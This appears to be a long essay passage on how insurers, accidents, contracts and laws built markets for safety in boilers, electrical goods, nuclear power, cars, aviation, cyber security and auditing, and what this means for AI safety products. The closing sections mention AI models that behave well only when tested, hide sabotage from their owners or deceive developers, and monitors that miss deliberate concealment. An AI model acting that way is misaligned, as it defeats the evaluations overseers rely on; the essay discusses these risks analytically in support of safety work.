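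Boiler deaths fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 51 in 1878–81 and 29 in 1883–85, even as the use of boilers grew. If fewer than a fifth of boilers were inspected in 1870, inspection alone can hardly explain this drop of nearly 60 per cent, unless many more owners signed up later. Bartrip suggests several other causes, including stronger steel, better riveting, improved medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability.

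### Hartford Steam Boiler and the American code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought combined boiler inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. The company, now called HSB, says its founders saw insurance as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee of a good inspection. This partly solved the problem of buyers who can't judge the quality of an inspection, because the company would lose money if its inspector was incompetent.

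An 1867 explosion at a cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, illustrates the risks that owners tolerated. According to Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers*, the boiler was about 17 months old and its maker had already patched it three times. The mill engineer's daughter testified that he feared an explosion and had told the girls who worked there where to run. The engineer and five others died, including an eleven-year-old boy on his first day. A coroner's jury heard almost two weeks of testimony but could not identify the cause. A court later found the owners liable, but Winpenny notes that most injured workers stood little chance against an employer.

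Boiler insurance was fairly cheap. In Hartford's early days, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of insurance would have paid $40 a year, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written by a member of the trade in about 1916. By then inspection took about half of all premiums, and insurers that skimped on it risked much heavier losses. The first policies covered the owner's boilers, machinery and buildings. Later ones also covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, which new state compensation laws had made more expensive.

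The market grew slowly. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported in April 1869 that one insurer, apparently Hartford, had 2,500 boilers in its care. Hartford had no American competitor for 17 years, but by about 1916 thirteen companies sold boiler insurance.

Explosions still became more frequent. Hartford recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, and 365 explosions in 1897, according to Winpenny. For the early 1900s, the California Department of Industrial Relations gives 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year. The number of boilers was also rising, so each one may have become safer, but after forty years of voluntary insurance, boiler explosions were killing more people a year than in 1880.

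State laws did little at first. Scientific American's 1869 editorial *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection and dismissed the existing state rules as almost worthless. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that boiler makers adopted Hartford's 1888 construction standards through their trade association. They also campaigned for state inspection laws during the 1890s but failed every time, according to an article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes. Legislators worried about the cost to people who used portable boilers on farms and oil wells, although 1,985 of the 2,142 explosions reported from 1886 to 1896 happened in country districts.

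Opinion changed after March 1905, when a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes how a five-member board then drafted rules, including limits on pressure, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. ASME followed with a national code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, which states could adopt as law. Some boiler makers opposed the pressure limits, and one accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

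Almost fifty years passed between Hartford's first policies and the code. Boilers are now very safe. PHCPPros' *Are Boilers Dangerous?* cites an average of 1.3 deaths a year from 2020 to 2024 and attributes the low number to better controls and lower pressures.

### Careful owners or effective inspectors

A witness told Parliament in 1870 that the firms that paid for inspection were well run and kept their boilers in good order anyway. If so, a simple comparison of insured and uninsured boilers exaggerates what inspectors achieved.

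Suppose Britain had 100,000 boilers, 20,000 of them inspected, and 48 explosions a year, close to the average for the 1860s. Suppose also that two of the explosions were in inspected boilers and 46 in the rest (an invented split). The inspected boilers would have had 11.5 explosions at the uninspected rate, so inspection seems to have prevented 9.5. But if their owners were so careful that these boilers would have had only four explosions without inspection, it prevented two.

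Inspectors found many dangerous defects, which is evidence that they did more than visit boilers that were already well kept. The California department cites figures from Hartford's journal that show 3.8 million internal inspections, 603,683 dangerous defects and 29,978 condemned boilers from 1866 to 1920. If one in a hundred of those defects would have led to an explosion, repairs prevented about 6,000 explosions. Hartford had an interest in reporting defects, but even careful owners probably missed many of them.

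Locomotive boilers are an example of law improving safety without much help from insurers. Fitch says they exploded unusually often and most were uninsured. In 1911 the U.S. Congress created fifty inspection districts, each with a federal inspector. About five years later, Fitch reported noticeably fewer explosions in the latest year or two of statistics.

The longer record for steamboats is less favourable to both insurers and legislators. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated the rate of explosions on America's western rivers per mile travelled by passengers and crew. Their yearly figures average 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52, and 2.4 in the five years after a federal safety law of 1852. The rate had fallen by about four-fifths before the law cut the remainder by roughly 70 per cent. An earlier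 law, from 1838, had no such effect. Langlois and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to better equipment, such as pumps that kept boilers full while a boat was docked. They suggest that government-funded research into why boilers burst may have done more for safety than the government's rules.

Boiler insurers probably prevented many explosions among their customers. But they could not reach owners who didn't want insurance, and in the United States those owners seem to have included many of the most dangerous ones.

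### Electrical goods

Electric wiring started fires, and fire insurers paid for much of the damage. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a small testing laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers. It became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. Trout cites the insurers' funding of electrical standards as one case in which insurers helped society adopt a new technology safely.

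Unlike Hartford, the laboratory tested products such as lamps and switches that manufacturers submitted, and let them sell those that passed under its label. Shoppers who couldn't judge a lamp's wiring could look for the label instead.

Insurers had a reason to fund this jointly, because safer switches would reduce fires in the buildings each of them covered. Trout similarly argues that a homeowner who builds a fire-resistant brick house isn't paid for the protection it gives the neighbours, while an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood pays fewer claims when fires don't spread.

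The label became a condition of sale in stages. The National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, set rules for safe wiring, and many cities wrote it into law. Local inspectors couldn't test every switch, so they relied on the laboratory's approval. In the early 1970s, more than 75 years after Merrill started, the new federal workplace safety regulator required approved electrical equipment in most workplaces. The label had long been common by then. Even now, no general federal law requires it on a household lamp, but large shops are reluctant to sell one without it.

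It's hard to say how many fires the label prevented, because fires often destroy the evidence of how they began, and because electric light replaced gas lamps and candles, which also caused fires. The case is good evidence that insurers can create a mark of quality that buyers trust, but weaker evidence that the mark saved lives.

### Nuclear power

The market for nuclear insurance began before there were any victims. Utilities in the United States were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to cover a disaster of unknown size on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory for reactor operators almost from the start. It also set out who would be liable for an accident, and the government agreed to cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers so that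 no single company would have to bear the losses from a catastrophe.

The law also capped the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. Neither the operator nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. Trout notes that American Nuclear Insurers' maximum cover has barely risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

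American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's private safety index. The insurer's engineers can apparently tell safer plants from less safe ones, but this doesn't show that their inspections made the plants safer.

In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to assess each site. The utilities also insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the firms it covers. NEIL covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacing lost power, whereas American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. NEIL takes the institute's assessments into account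 when it sets premiums, so a bad report raises the owner's premiums.

Trout also argues that insurers judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for about one serious accident with core damage every 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. With a hundred reactors running, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found a rate closer to the insurers' figure.

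This comparison calls for care. Premiums cover overheads, profit and a margin for uncertainty as well as accidents, so working backwards from them can overstate the danger insurers saw. Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to the 1970s, but the 1981 study appeared after the Three Mile Island accident. If it used premiums set after the accident, the insurers had evidence that was unavailable when the 1975 report was written. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, so one in 400 would also be much too pessimistic for later decades. The result is an encouraging sign of insurers' caution, but it is a single case.

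Trout says that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and gives insurers part of the credit. Nobody can say how much insurers contributed, because a federal regulator and the industry's own inspectors also oversee the plants, and there is no comparable group of uninsured commercial reactors.

### Terrorism cover after 2001

Insurers can also leave a market when the risk turns out to be larger than they thought. Before September 11, 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers had not reacted much to earlier attacks, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This suggests that small failures may not prompt a market to prepare for large ones.

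The September 11 attacks in 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then added exclusions (clauses that remove a class of losses from a policy) or charged far more for less cover. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

Banks often require terrorism insurance before they lend, so major construction projects stalled. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 committed the federal government to sharing the losses from a large attack and made insurers offer the cover.

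Insurance creates demand for safety only if the insurer knows which risks it covers. Until 2001 insurers had not charged for terrorism, and they had little reason to make their customers guard against it. Trout distinguishes between dangers that insurers know they cover, which they tend to price well, and dangers that they don't realise they cover. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, but insurers of business interruption took heavy losses because many wrongly believed that their policies excluded them.

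### The conditions these markets shared

The entries in this table are judgments based on the cases above.

| Condition | Boilers | Electrical goods | Nuclear power | Terrorism before 2001 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents also damage the buyer's property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, but strangers could bear most of a catastrophe |
| Frequent losses, or few sites to watch | Frequent losses | Frequent losses | Few sites | Neither | Frequent small losses and few frontier developers |
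| Engineers can identify causes | Increasingly | Usually | Usually | Attackers choose their method | Often not |
| Inspectors can find faults in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, through testing |
| The technology changes slowly | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Attackers adapt | No |
| One failure leaves other customers unharmed | Usually | Usually | No | No | No |

AI meets some of these conditions. Small losses are common enough for insurers to learn something about everyday failures. There are fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear plants, so a single group of inspectors could visit them all. Trout also points out that engineers can stress-test a live AI system cheaply, which nobody would do to a working reactor.

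Inspectors can recognize dangerous faults without fully understanding what causes accidents, so the need to identify causes needn't be a large obstacle. In 1867, when Hartford was already in business, the Lancaster jury couldn't explain the explosion it investigated, but inspectors knew that a cracked plate was dangerous. AI testers can similarly find that a system leaks customers' records before anyone understands why. Looking for faults helps less with a type of accident that has never happened, because nobody yet knows which faults lead to it.

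A more serious difference is that AI models change faster than boilers did. A boiler changed little in the months after an inspection, and Hartford could use what it learned from one for years. An AI developer may replace its model several times in a year. Its customers also share the same model, so a single fault can cause losses for all of them at once. Nuclear insurers faced losses too large for any one company and needed a pool, a cap on liability and a government guarantee.

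Inspection may also work less well for AI. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Boiler inspectors did not face this problem, because a corroded plate looks the same whether or not an inspector is present.

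## How accidents and law made safety sell in cars, aircraft and computer security

Insurers paid for boiler inspections because explosions cost them money, but a car crash in the 1950s cost the carmaker almost nothing. Drivers and their insurers paid for the damage, and courts didn't yet hold manufacturers liable for designs that made injuries worse. Carmakers therefore had little reason to add safety features unless buyers asked for them or the law required them.

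### Ford's 1956 safety package

The first attempt to sell seat belts on a large scale went badly. In 1949 Nash Motors put them in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that only 1,000 had been used. This account comes from *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the US Department of Transportation, which regulates carmakers. By 1955 the evidence for belts was much better. Cornell University researchers had shown that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford compared 81 cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them, in similar accidents, and found about 60 per cent less injury with belts.

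Ford put stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel in all its 1956 models, and offered seat belts and dashboard padding as options. It was unsure whether buyers wanted belts, and fitting five in every car would have cost it about $37.5 million. Ford spent a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget on promoting safety.

People still disagree about whether the campaign failed. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a museum's note on one of the advertisements, says that selling safety did not increase car sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell". Ronan replies that 1956 was a bad year for the whole industry. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 per cent and the industry's by 26.6 per cent, while Ford's market share rose from 27.6 to 28.4 per cent, a gain equivalent to roughly 50,000 cars. Some Ford executives credited the campaign with 200,000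 more sales than they had expected, but that figure is hard to check because it depends on their forecast. The campaign probably didn't hurt Ford, but there is only weak evidence that it helped.

Sales of the optional equipment are a better measure of demand. Ford reported that 45 per cent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though Ronan elsewhere gives 11.2 per cent for belts. On sales of about 1.47 million cars, that is between 165,000 and 210,000 orders for belts. By comparison, only 4 per cent of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Many people evidently wanted belts, but at least six in seven buyers did not order them.

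Buyers also had trouble telling good seat belts from bad ones. In 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands and failed 26 of them, including some that carmakers sold as options. The American Standards Association had tried to write a standard but dropped the project after the carmakers' trade association, whose leading member was General Motors, objected.

Ford began to play down safety in early 1956, as Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. The campaigner Ralph Nader later wrote that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to stop promoting safety, because talk of crashes made all cars less attractive. Ronan estimates that the resulting ten-year delay in adopting seat belts led to 200,000 deaths. This is much too high, because it assumes everyone would have worn them. In the early 1980s, when nearly every American car had belts, about 14 per cent of people wore them. At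 that rate, Ford's own estimate of the benefit implies that the delay led to about 28,000 deaths.

### What car buyers chose and what the law required

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use its patent for free. This made the better belt cheaper to supply, but it gave Volvo's rivals no new customers. US law did not require the belt in American cars until the 1974 models.

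Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in 1965. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. Cars killed about 50,000 Americans that year, but mostly one or two at a time, and it took a scandal to get a law passed. Federal rules required seat belts in new cars from January 1968, nineteen years after Nash first offered them, though some states had acted earlier and most makers were already fitting front belts as standard by the mid-1960s.

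Putting belts in cars was easier than getting people to wear them. Regulators tried a device that stopped 1974 models from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. Laws against driving unbelted worked better. New York's took effect in December 1984, and most other states followed. About half of Americans in front seats wore belts by 1990 and 90 per cent by 2016. Public campaigns and changing habits presumably contributed too.

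Airbags took longer still. General Motors offered them on some large cars from late 1973 and sold only about 10,000 in three model years. The government ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection, then cancelled the order in 1981. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. By 1990 Chrysler was fitting driver's airbags as standard in the cars it built in the United States. Congress required airbags in all new cars from September 1997. By then many buyers wanted them, so the law mostly completed a change already well under way.

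Insurers also helped buyers compare cars. They pay for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which began publishing crash-test ratings in 1995. The government had run its own tests since the late 1970s. As with electrical testing, insurers shared the cost because safer products would mean smaller claims for all of them.

Automatic emergency braking shows how much demand for safety had changed in the sixty years or so since Ford's campaign. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised the institute and the federal regulator that they would make it standard on nearly all new cars. All had done so by the end of 2023, before the government finished writing a rule to require it. Carmakers now had several reasons to fit such equipment, and fewer might have been enough. Shoppers read safety ratings, regulators might act, and injured people could sue, since a federal appeals court had ruled in 1968 that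 carmakers could be liable for designs that worsened injuries.

A weakness of ratings is that carmakers design cars to pass the tests. In 2012 the institute added a test in which just the front corner of the car hits a barrier. The first eleven models tested were all from luxury or near-luxury brands, and only three did well.

### Ground-proximity warnings, from invention to mandate

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside they haven't noticed. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* reports that after a series of such accidents in the late 1960s, a study concluded that a warning could have prevented most of them. Aviation Week's *C. Donald Bateman* dates the first ground-proximity warning system to 1969 and credits Bateman, an engineer, with pioneering it. The system measured the aircraft's height above the ground with a radio altimeter and sounded an alarm if the aircraft got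 dangerously close.

Scandinavian Airlines and Pan Am placed the first orders for the ground-proximity warning system, according to AviationPros' *Honeywell's Don Bateman Named 2013 Recipient of Elmer A. Sperry Award*, a press release from the system's maker. It isn't clear how many airlines bought the system before they had to. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain west of Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. An altimeter horn gave the crew about six seconds' warning, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Before the end of the month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made ground-proximity warnings compulsory on large jets.

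The mandate came five years after the invention but only weeks after the crash. The FAA could act quickly because a product that addressed the cause of the crash was already on sale. The accidents of the late 1960s had led to a study and an invention rather than a mandate.

The cycle then repeated. The original system sensed only the ground below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of steep mountains ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet equipped with it hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. An enhanced version, which compared the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain, went on sale in 1996. According to the NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, the FAA extended its rules in March 2000 to require such a system on most turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats.

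Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91* reports that these crashes fell from 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s to 0.15 by 2015. Most of the rest happened where no version of the system was mandatory. This is good evidence that the warnings worked, though they probably don't explain the whole 90 per cent fall. Navigation and air traffic control also improved, and places without the mandate may have had older aircraft and less radar.

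### Why airlines had more reason to buy

When a jet crashes, the airline loses the aircraft, its crew and the trust of many customers. Suppose an airline in the 1960s had 100 jets, each making 2,000 flights a year, and a crash cost it $50 million. (The fleet and the cost are invented.) At the decade's rate of 1.5 crashes per million departures, the airline could expect 0.3 crashes a year, at a cost of $15 million. A warning system that prevented all of them would have been worth $150,000 a year for each jet.

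If the private benefit was so large, it's surprising that the FAA needed to require the device. One reason may be that a small airline would rarely have such a crash. With five jets, it could expect one every 67 years, and its insurer would pay for much of the damage. Early systems also gave false alarms, which made them less attractive to pilots.

Aviation companies have other reasons to take care. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study by Will Hunt, which found that they invest in testing without being prompted and share their mistakes unusually openly. Passengers can choose another airline, and one company's crash makes them more nervous about flying with any airline. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. General Motors had reportedly objected to Ford's advertisements for much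 the same reason. But aviation companies that avoided competing on safety still had to satisfy regulators and learn from published accident investigations, while carmakers in 1956 faced no comparable pressure.

In 2022 the risk of death on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). At that rate, a person who took one flight a day could expect to go about 25,000 years without a fatal accident.

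Strong incentives can fail even in aviation. Boeing had a great deal to lose from a crash, yet it in effect let customers choose whether to have a safety feature on the 737 MAX. Two crashes of that model in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In each crash, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had an alert to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on planes whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator, and neither of the crashed planes had it. The alert may not have prevented the crashes.

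### Computer security

In the 1990s, a shop that lost its customers' card numbers could often keep quiet about it. A California law that took effect in July 2003 required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Every state had a similar law by 2018.

These laws make companies bear some of their customers' losses, without requiring them to buy any particular product. Suppose a chain of shops has a 2 per cent chance each year of a theft that would cost its customers $20 million. If the chain can hide the theft, it may lose nothing. If it has to write to every customer, it may lose $5 million in postage, lawsuits and lost business. A product that halves the risk is then worth $50,000 a year to the chain instead of nothing. That is still only a quarter of the $200,000 a year it is worth to the customers.

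*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by only about 6 per cent on average.

Card companies created demand for computer security by contract. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and others agreed on a common security standard and imposed it on shops through the banks that handle the shops' card payments. Shops had to comply or stop taking cards, which few could afford to do, so the standard reached almost all of them without a federal law.

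The retailer Target passed its assessment under this standard in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million of its customers' cards. Target had also bought software that detected the attack, but this didn't prevent the theft because staff didn't act on the alerts.

The security standard mainly gave shops a reason to pass an assessment. The card companies had more success when they gave shops a reason to stop fraud, by changing who paid for it. From October 2015, an American shop that couldn't read a card's chip generally had to bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit of that card. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76 per cent at shops that had installed chip readers. Total losses fell by less because some criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip doesn't help.

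Business customers created another market. A company that stores its data with a software supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's security, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced this format in about 2011. An accountant checks whether the supplier's security controls are suitably designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period of months. No general law requires the report, but many suppliers can't sell to a bank without one.

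Critics complain that this has become box-ticking, and the incentives make the complaint plausible. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, and also chooses many of the controls the accountant will test. If a $30,000 report wins a $200,000 contract, the supplier wants the cheapest report the customer will accept. The customer's purchasing department may mainly want proof that it asked for a report. A stricter test would benefit the people whose data could leak, but not necessarily the supplier or the customer.

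Insurers have more reason to care whether security works, because they pay when it fails. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s, and for years insurers relied largely on questionnaires to assess applicants. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Travelers learned of the problem only after a ransomware attack, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

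Ransomware had already made insurers stricter. Premiums roughly doubled for many American customers in 2021, and insurers increasingly refused to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication or secure backups. Newer firms such as Coalition, founded in 2017, scan their customers' internet-facing systems throughout the policy term and warn them about new weaknesses. Like a boiler inspection, and unlike a questionnaire, a scan checks the systems directly, and an insurer can repeat it every day at little cost. But an outside scan can't show whether staff respond to alerts or whether backups work.

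Coalition advertises that its customers make fewer claims than the market average. As with insured boilers, this may partly be because careful companies choose an insurer that scans their systems. National totals are also inconclusive. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, but much of that came from investment scams and other frauds that company security wouldn't stop. There is much better evidence that particular measures work than that security spending as a whole has reduced losses.

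### Financial audits before the law required them

The accountants who write SOC 2 reports belong to a profession whose main product, the financial audit, sold well before federal law required it. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (2021), Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues examined the annual reports of 1,528 American public companies. The share with an outside audit rose from under 30 per cent in 1900 to about 80 per cent in 1933. The next year, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which soon required audits.

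The requirement did little to increase auditing. The average audit rate was about 16 percentage points higher after 1934 than before, but most of that increase continued the earlier trend. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the requirement added eight points at most. Their figures agree with George Benston's smaller 1969 study, which covered 333 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 508 in 1934.

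*The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) records a similar figure. In 1933 the president of New York's society of accountants told senators that 85 per cent of companies on the exchange had independent audits. The accountants had an interest because Congress was considering government auditors, and they persuaded it to rely on private ones. They therefore got a mandate without the government competition that boiler insurers had feared one would bring.

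Some of this demand was not strictly voluntary, because from April 1932 the exchange asked companies that wanted a listing to promise annual audits. But most public companies already had them by then. Managers had to convince outside investors that the accounts were honest, and an audit helped. Companies therefore gained directly from reassuring the people whom audits protected. A carmaker in 1956 did not gain in this way from reassuring the people its customers might hit.

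Auditing became widespread, but that did not guarantee it was done well. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, the accountants' representative answered, "Our conscience." Wiesen reports that in the 1930s the profession recommended, but did not require, that auditors inspect a company's inventory and confirm with its debtors what they owed. The lack of a requirement became a scandal when the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented much of its inventory.

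The law may have improved what investors learned even though it created few new customers for auditors. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) compared companies that had withheld their sales figures before 1934 with companies that had published them. After the Act, the share prices of companies that had withheld sales figures responded more to their earnings announcements, especially where the SEC enforced the rules more actively. Bourveau and colleagues found no significant change in the market value or ease of trading of companies that had to start buying audits. The two results are compatible because the first study covered the whole Act, including disclosure rules and enforcement, while the second concentrated on the audit requirement.

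### Accident, law and contract as models for AI

These markets took very different lengths of time to reach a legal mandate, if they reached one at all.

| Product | First sold in the US | Federal requirement | Gap | Demand before the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts in new cars | 1949, by Nash | 1968 | 19 years | At most one in seven Ford buyers in 1956, but standard in front by the mid-1960s |
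| Airbags | 1973 | 1997 | 24 years | Very low in the 1970s, high by the 1990s |
| Ground-proximity warnings | About 1969 | 1974 | 5 years | Some airlines |
| Enhanced version | 1996 | 2000 | 4 years | Some large airlines |
| Financial audits | Before 1900 | 1934 | Over 34 years | About 80 per cent of public companies |
| SOC 2 reports | About 2011 | None | None so far | Many business customers insist on them |

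Crashes led to mandates fastest when a suitable product was already on sale. This supports Hobbhahn's case for building AI safety products early, since regulators responding to an accident are likely to choose from what exists. The rogue agents of summer 2026 fit this pattern fairly well, because companies already sold tools to monitor and restrict agents. A model that deceives its developer fits less well, because no product yet detects deception as reliably as an altimeter detects the ground. An accident of that kind might lead only to a study, as the crashes of the late 1960s did.

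Private contracts work best when the seller needs the people at risk. A bank that deploys a supplier's AI agents can refuse to sign without evidence that the agents are safe, much as investors could refuse to buy shares in an unaudited company. I expect AI versions of the SOC 2 report to spread for this reason, and to draw the same complaint about box-ticking.

This doesn't help strangers whom an AI disaster might harm, because they have no contract with the developer that they could refuse to sign. The card companies could impose terms on every shop because every shop needed their services. Frontier developers have similar power over the businesses that use their models, but few outsiders have such power over the developers. Cloud providers and large investors come closest, but they also profit when the developers grow quickly.

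Aviation and frontier AI both have a few large companies that suffer from one another's accidents, but airlines are an imperfect model for AI developers. An airline bears much of the cost of its own crashes, while an AI developer might not bear the cost of its accidents. According to Gupta's summary of Hunt, aviation companies have also introduced AI cautiously, starting with maintenance and route planning before flight control. AI developers, by contrast, often release a general-purpose model to millions of people at once.

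Law mattered most where buyers would not have chosen safety for themselves, as with the large majority of Ford's customers in 1956. A law that requires a particular device, like a seat belt, would be harder to write for AI. The National Academies explain that engineers show a car or aircraft to be safe by defining the conditions in which it will operate, listing the hazards and reducing each to a tolerable level. Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model. A duty to report failures, like the one in California's breach law, needs much less technical agreement and could come sooner. Judging by the 6 per cent fall in identity theft, it would create some demand for safety but leave most of the problem unsolved.

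## Building a safety company on a bet about future AI

A company that wants to stop advanced AI systems from deceiving their makers has to guess which failures will appear, whereas the engineers who built ground-proximity warnings for aircraft already knew what kind of crash they wanted to prevent. The company also has to stay in business until those failures appear.

### Five guesses multiplied together

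The bet has five parts:

1. AI gains a particular capability, such as running a research project for months without help.
2. A particular failure appears with it, such as sabotage that the system hides from its owner.
3. Someone is willing to pay an outside company to prevent that failure.
4. The product the company sells today still works on those systems.
5. The company survives until then.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the five chances are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Each is at least even, but multiplied together they give the founder only about an 8 per cent chance of winning the whole bet. An investor with many such bets might still accept those odds if the payoff were large enough.

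Founders have the most influence over whether the company survives. If customers with present-day problems pay enough to raise the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, the total rises to about 15 per cent. But those customers may want a different product. If serving them halves the chance that the product works on later systems, from 0.6 to 0.3, the total falls to 7.6 per cent, slightly lower than it would have been without them. In this example, the extra customers improve the bet only if the chance that the product works on later systems stays above one in three.

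Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is estimated assuming that the earlier parts have come true. Estimating them separately can give the wrong total, because the parts often share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the capability is certain to arrive within two years, and the company has a 0.8 chance of lasting that long. If it is slow, the capability has a 0.6 chance of arriving, but only after six years, and the company has a 0.2 chance of lasting that long. The average chances are still 0.8 for the capability and 0.5 for the company. But the chance that the capability arrives while the company still exists is 0.46 rather than 0.40, which raises the total from 8.4 to 9.7 per cent.

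The same AI advance that creates the need for a safety product can also hurt the company selling it. An AI system that can do months of research may be able to write a decent monitor in an afternoon, so the capability the founder was waiting for could make customers less willing to pay an outsider. A radically new kind of AI might cause the failure the founder predicted but also make the company's existing product useless.

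### Two kinds of transfer

Hobbhahn's argument in *The case for AGI safety products* rests almost entirely on transfer, the degree to which work on today's AI also makes later, more capable systems safer. He accepts that turning research into a product is a distraction if transfer is too low. He is also less sure that the argument holds for superintelligence than for AI that can merely do long research projects.

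Safety work done today will transfer to later AI systems only if they resemble current ones. Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate research to come from the current method, in which developers train a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) on huge amounts of data, and then by trial and error on longer and longer tasks. He expects advances in memory and continual learning, but doesn't think they will change the method fundamentally. Security controls should then carry over well, because they depend more on what a system can access than on how it works inside. Software for running tests should need only modest changes. Monitoring might still work even if a model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, because agents will probably still use ordinary code to operate other software. Interpretability tools may carry over only in part. Hobbhahn acknowledges that anyone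 who thinks safety depends mainly on a theoretical breakthrough should reject this argument.

Transfer between problems means that solving a common problem also helps with a rarer and more dangerous one. Sometimes both problems need the same new method. For example, a reliable way to read a model's internal state could help a bank explain why it refused a loan and help a developer find a hidden goal. In other cases the same solution works for both. Access controls that keep a dishonest employee away from secret files also restrict a misaligned AI. Common problems also supply much more data. A company that watches a million agent sessions will see many deleted files, and can soon tell whether a new version of its product catches more of these deletions.

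But an agent that deletes files by accident doesn't try to hide it. A monitor with an excellent record of catching accidents could still be poor at detecting deliberate concealment, and the company would have few real examples of concealment to test it on.

Apollo's own experience is a reason for caution about how well safety work carries over to later models. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), tests on current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and future models will probably be much harder to align. By September the company had also concluded that testing a model just before release was not enough. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the summer's incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier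 in development. Apollo's expertise carried over better than its tests did, since OpenAI then invited Apollo's staff in to do a different kind of evaluation.

### Finding a product with customers now

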